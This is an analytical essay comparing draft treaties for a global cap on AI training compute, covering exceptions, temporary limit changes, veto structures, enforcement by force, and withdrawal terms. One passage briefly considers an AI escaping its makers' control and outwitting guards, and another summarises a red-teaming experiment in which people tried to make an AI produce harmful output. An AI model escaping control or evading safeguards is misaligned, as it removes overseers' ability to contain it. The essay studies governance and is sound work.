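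Scher and colleagues deliberately chose a low cap because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and they consider it far worse to set the limit too high than too low. But a low cap blocks more harmless projects than a higher one would, so it has a greater need for exceptions.

### Exceptions for safe uses

Under Article IV, the Director-General of the treaty's technical body judges which activities are safe enough for a larger run, but the United States or China can veto that decision on the Executive Council. The article does not require an applicant to show that it needs the larger run, or specify what must happen to the model afterwards.

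The Director-General would find it hard to decide what is safe. In their notes on the article, Scher and colleagues explain that they limit computation because nobody can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do before someone trains it. Yet the Director-General would have to make that prediction for each exception. Prediction is easier for narrow systems. A model trained only on lung scans will probably not learn to write computer viruses, however much computation its training uses. But a safety evaluation may involve training a large general model to find out whether it is dangerous, so the label "safety" is little help in judging the risk.

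Testing models after training would help only partly. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, cites a warning from Britain's AI Security Institute that tests can't currently certify a system as safe. A model that fails a test for a dangerous skill probably lacks the skill, but nobody can list every skill worth testing for.

The draft also leaves unclear whether the United States and China must each approve an exempt run or merely not object to it. Article IV requires both inspectors' signatures for every run above 10^22 FLOP, which, read literally, includes runs under an exception. It is also unclear whether an exception can lift the limit on post-training, because the article mentions only the main ban.

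A party that discovers an illegal run must stop it, but the run may resume if the technical body approves. The article gives no criteria for this approval. A developer could therefore start a run without permission and ask for it once someone noticed.

Permission to exceed the training limits matters more under this draft than permission to exceed a cap on oil or coffee, because it can determine whether a data centre is lawful or a possible military target. The draft presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, and it lets other states use force to prevent that.

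### The thirty-day power

Article III lets the Director-General change the training limits for thirty days without the Executive Council's approval if inaction would pose a security risk, but it does not say that the change must tighten them. Scher and colleagues probably meant tightening, since they write elsewhere that relaxing the treaty requires the Council's consensus, but the text would allow a temporary increase without that consensus. For example, if a country outside the treaty seemed about to train a dangerous model, member states might say they needed a larger model of their own to defend against it. The Director-General could then conclude that keeping the cap was the security risk, much as the United States reasoned about Japanese battleships in 1938.

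A month is long enough to exceed the cap by a huge margin. The draft mentions data centres with hundreds of thousands of chips. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations per second at its peak, and thirty days contain 2,592,000 seconds. If 100,000 of these chips ran at 40 per cent of their peak, they would perform

100,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP.

That is about 100 times the ban's threshold of 10^24 FLOP, which the chips would pass after seven hours. A time limit alone therefore does not limit how much computation a release allows. The treaty would also need a ceiling in FLOP or a limit on the number of chips. About 1,000 H100s at the same speed would take the full thirty days to reach 10^24 FLOP.

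The Council has only weak control over this power. Article III gives each member a veto over the technical body's decisions, which may let either country cancel a change early. But under the same article, temporary changes "remain in effect for thirty days", and a Director-General could read this as protection from a veto. The Council can dismiss the Director-General only if both members agree. The article does not prevent the Director-General from issuing a new thirty-day change when the first one lapses.

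Drafters could fix most of this by letting the Director-General lower the limits but not raise them.

### Disputes, force and withdrawal

Article XI gives a country accused of breaking the rules 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the accuser can ask the Executive Council to help resolve it. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the country give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force. The article does not mention a court.

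The procedure is much faster than the fishing panels that ruled within eleven weeks. It may still be too slow, because in five days the 100,000 chips in the example would perform about 17 times the banned amount of computation.

The Council acts by consensus, so the United States and China can each block a finding against itself or an inspection of a suspicious site on its territory. Other countries have no vote. A small country that suspects the United States of misusing an exception can complain and get an answer, but it can't get a ruling that the United States opposes.

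Article XII allows "Protective Actions" against any state that is developing superintelligence in violation of the treaty, or is about to, whether or not that state has joined. These include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Before acting, a state must try sanctions and other peaceful means unless the matter is urgent. It must publish its reasons and stop once the threat has ended, and the other parties promise not to retaliate. The Council reviews each action afterwards, though here too the United States or China could block criticism of its own actions.

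A training run with valid permission does not violate the training limits, so it should be safe from attack unless someone claims that its real aim is superintelligence. But Scher and colleagues concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it considers necessary for its security. In the 1930s, a naval power that distrusted a rival's use of the escalator clause could build a ship of its own, whereas a state that distrusts an AI exception might bomb the data centre. This danger is a strong reason to tell all the parties the purpose and size of any exempt run. Yet the article on training does not require officials to publish the exceptions they grant, and similar secrecy harmed the nuclear deal with Iran.

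Article XV lets a state leave the treaty with twelve months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, but on paper the state can't escape the cap by leaving. During that year it must hand over or disable all its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment. After it leaves, other states may still attack it if it works towards superintelligence.

North Korea built nuclear weapons after leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted the sanctions that followed, so a determined state might ignore these conditions too. But most states would lose a great deal by withdrawing, so one that wanted more computing power would have good reason to seek an exception instead. States would therefore push harder for exceptions than they do in OPEC+, which the United Arab Emirates could leave within weeks.

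### Two vetoes or fifteen votes

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about the dangers of superintelligence, shares much of its wording with the draft just described but replaces the two-country council with one of fifteen members. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats, and the treaty's parties elect the other ten. No member has a veto. An exception above the cap needs a two-thirds majority, while a simple majority can extend the Director-General's temporary changes beyond thirty days.

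Under these voting rules, if all fifteen members vote, an exception needs ten votes but a new cap needs only eight. Raising the cap for the whole world would therefore take fewer votes than letting one hospital exceed it. The lower threshold may be meant to let the council tighten the cap quickly, but it also applies to loosening it.

A large advantage of giving the United States and China vetoes is that both might then join the treaty. They lead the development of advanced AI, so a cap would achieve little unless both took part. In a council of fifteen without vetoes, the other thirteen members could approve an exception that both countries considered dangerous. A country that lost such a vote might leave the treaty or attack the data centre covered by the exception.

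The two vetoes also encourage bargaining. The United States could block a Chinese medical project until China approved an American one. If they made a deal, both would get their exceptions, and everyone else would share the risk without having a vote. A council of fifteen makes such deals harder, because the two countries would need to persuade eight more members.

The two drafts differ on whether silence counts as approval. In the two-country draft, an exception stands unless someone vetoes it, so a government that misread an application could let it through by accident. *If Anyone Builds It* requires the fifteen-member council to vote in favour. For smaller runs, between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the two-country draft instead requires signatures from both inspectors, while *If Anyone Builds It* treats thirty days of silence from the treaty's agency as approval, though the agency can extend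 that period.

When one mistake could do permanent harm, requiring a vote to approve an override seems safer than approving it if nobody objects. Drafters could require both a two-thirds vote of the larger council and the consent of the United States and China for any training run above the cap. Few applicants would win approval, but the council could not outvote either country, and the two countries could not approve a run by themselves. The same rule would work badly for lowering the cap, because either country could keep it too high.

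### One laboratory above the cap

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) also proposes a cap of 10^24 FLOP, but with no exceptions. Besides limiting training, the treaty would require states to ban the use and possession of AI systems above the cap, for both civilian and military purposes. Owners of the many existing models above 10^24 FLOP would apparently have to give them up.

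The only lawful way to exceed this cap is to raise it for everyone. The parties would promise to negotiate the creation of an international agency, which could lift the cap if it had "compelling evidence" that "they" could safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence. It is unclear whether "they" means the agency or the parties, and the text contains no voting rule for the decision. Until the agency existed, the parties would meet at least once a year to review the cap. States would settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means, and could leave with six months' notice after extraordinary events.

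Miotti also makes the agency responsible for research on very powerful AI, without saying whether it may exceed the cap to do so. An earlier proposal, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), would explicitly allow only one institution in the world, an international laboratory, to train models above a set amount of computation, for which it suggests 10^24 FLOP. This is a standing exemption, because the laboratory would not need permission for each run.

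MAGIC would first try to build systems that were about as capable as GPT-4, a leading model at the time, and that it could prove safe. It would slowly move to more capable systems if it succeeded, and stop and wait for a breakthrough if it failed. Guards and strict secrecy rules would protect the laboratory, and its computers would not be connected to the internet. Member states would share the benefits.

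*Taking control* (2023), a policy paper by Miotti and Wasil, proposes that MAGIC, the only body allowed to exceed the cap, also enforce it on everyone else. It would be difficult for outsiders to check whether MAGIC itself was being careful.

The main objection to an exempt laboratory is that the cap exists because nobody, including an international laboratory, knows how to build such systems safely. If the cap is low enough to exceed harmlessly, countries will want to exceed it for important projects of their own. If it is so high that exceeding it might be disastrous, the laboratory shouldn't exceed it either. People might also accept a ban that applies to everyone but resent one that exempts a chosen few.

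This objection is strong if the danger is that an AI escapes its makers' control. A secure facility may not contain a system that can outwit its guards. The objection is weaker for other dangers, some of which depend on who builds the system. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that competition favours unsafe systems, because caution makes a product slower to develop and less useful. A laboratory with no competitors could stop without falling behind. It could also keep a dangerous model away from criminals more easily than several companies could.

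The objection also assumes that training is safe below the cap and unsafe above it, but the risk probably rises gradually. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by Tolga Bilge that reflects this with two limits. Only a joint laboratory could train models above 10^23 FLOP, and nobody could go above 2.5 × 10^25. MAGIC's exemption has no such upper limit. Bilge's upper limit is still 250 times the ordinary cap, and the 100,000 chips in the earlier example would reach it in about a week.

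### Raising the cap for good

Finke considers when the parties should raise the cap for everyone. Finke surveyed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found none that said what achievement would end the treaty entirely, so an AI treaty would have few examples to follow.

One possible condition is that AI systems already in use cause little harm. Reported incidents are fairly easy to count, and one database lists 370 for 2025. But someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an incident on purpose. A good record with today's models is also weak evidence about larger ones.

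A treaty could also lift the cap once countries have set up a joint AI project. If it required a particular country to take part, that country could keep the cap in place forever by refusing.

Finke considers progress in safety research a more accurate guide to the risk, but that progress is hard to measure. In one experiment, researchers paid people to try to make an AI system produce harmful output. After 3,000 hours, none of them had succeeded on all ten test cases, although many had succeeded on some. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have raised the cap too early.

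Because of this difficulty, Finke would leave the choice of conditions to a new organisation, which would have five years to propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If the parties could not agree on them by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. The four months' notice for withdrawal is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile among 86 agreements.

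Under Finke's plan the cap ends after five years unless the parties agree to extend it, so a government that wants to train larger models may only have to refuse an extension. The cap in the two-country draft lasts indefinitely, and either government can keep it by refusing to change it. An indefinite cap is safer if larger models could do irreversible harm, but a government may hesitate to sign a treaty that lets its main rival hold it to the cap forever.

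| Proposal | Who may exceed the cap | Who can change it for everyone | What happens if they can't agree | Notice to leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Anyone with an authorisation that neither the United States nor China vetoes | The Director-General for thirty days, then the two countries together | The cap stays | 12 months, and surrender of large groups of AI chips |
| If Anyone Builds It | Anyone with an authorisation that two-thirds of the council approve | The Director-General for thirty days, then a majority of the council | The cap stays | 12 months, and surrender of large groups of AI chips |
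| Miotti | Nobody | An agency that the parties have yet to create | The cap stays | 6 months |
| Finke | No individual exceptions recommended | The parties, on conditions that a new organisation proposes | The cap ends after five years | 4 months |

Calls by AI companies to slow development have been much less specific. At the World Economic Forum in 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured a slower pace but worried that an international agreement might not be feasible. In Finke's account of the conversation, neither proposed a numerical cap, so there was no limit to override.

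### Would exceptions make a compute cap last longer?

An exception could keep a country in the treaty when the cap would block a valuable project. Without one, a government whose scientists needed a larger medical model would have to give up the model, cheat or leave. This could happen under the draft cap, which is lower than the compute used to train several models released in 2025, but how often is uncertain. If most useful medical and driving systems need less than 10^24 FLOP, exceptions would do little to reduce the pressure to cheat or leave, though they would also do little harm.

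Exceptions can also correct a cap that turns out to be too strict, but only for one applicant at a time. If evidence showed that all models up to 10^25 FLOP were safe, raising the cap would be fairer than granting exceptions, which would give an advantage to the countries best at winning them.

One argument against exceptions is that a trained model lasts, so a developer can't make up for exceeding a cap by producing less later, as an oil producer can. Scher and colleagues accept that this is true of models already in circulation, so their draft limits further training instead of banning use. A treaty could require developers to keep an exempt model in a monitored facility and delete it when the project ends, but the lessons learned from training it might still spread. Hausenloy and colleagues warn that even safety research at MAGIC could produce methods that make the largest existing models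 much more capable.

Exceeding a cap even once could also do permanent harm. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has survived several countries' acquisition of nuclear weapons, but Scher and colleagues argue that an AI treaty could not survive the creation of a single superintelligence, so every decision to grant an exception would have to be right. Anyone who thinks superintelligence is far off, or easier to control, will accept more exceptions than Scher and colleagues do.

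Advances in AI also allow more capable models to be trained under a fixed cap each year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a run of 10^24 FLOP in five years would produce a model as capable as one that needs about 2.4 × 10^26 today. To hold capability constant, the parties would have to cut the cap by two-thirds each year. The cap would fall to 10^22, the level at which monitoring now starts, in just over four years. At the same rate, the largest group of chips that owners could keep unmonitored would shrink from 16 H100s to one in two and a half years.

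For this reason the draft also bans most research into better training methods. If the ban worked, the cap would loosen more slowly. Otherwise, exceptions would further weaken a cap that was already loosening. By the same estimate, the thirty-day run of 10^26 FLOP would be equivalent to about four years of progress, and inspectors would not have time to adapt before it happened.

The Director-General could reasonably have the power to lower the cap alone, but raising it should require wide agreement. Lowering it by mistake would delay some useful projects by a month, whereas raising it by mistake may allow someone to train a model that nobody can recall. The 2025 draft already gives the technical body a similar one-way power to pause a training run that shows worrying behaviour.

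However, a tightening that lapses after thirty days would not address steady progress. The United States or China could restore the old cap by withholding approval, and progress would have made that cap less restrictive than when they agreed to it. Drafters could instead schedule a yearly cut that took effect unless the Council voted to stop it. If progress slowed, the cuts might go too far, and governments might then demand more exceptions.

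Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty that gives regulators the power to stop training, instead of the power to exempt it from a ban. Developers could train models above a threshold under close oversight, and a network of national safety institutes could pause a project whose risks were unacceptable. Such a treaty would be easier to sign because it would ban nothing outright. But a training run would continue whenever inspectors were unsure or slow, while under a ban it would never have started.

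The exceptions most likely to stabilise a cap cover only narrow systems, limit training compute in FLOP, and require the model to be kept under guard. For example, a limit of 3 × 10^24 FLOP would put an exempt training run about one year ahead of the cap at the historical rate of progress. A rival would have little reason to fear a model of that size built to read lung scans.

An exception for a large general model is much more likely to break the cap. If the Director-General raised the limit for a month to respond to a threat from outside the treaty, the United States and China would each expect the other to use the whole month. Neither could safely hold back, even if both doubted the threat.
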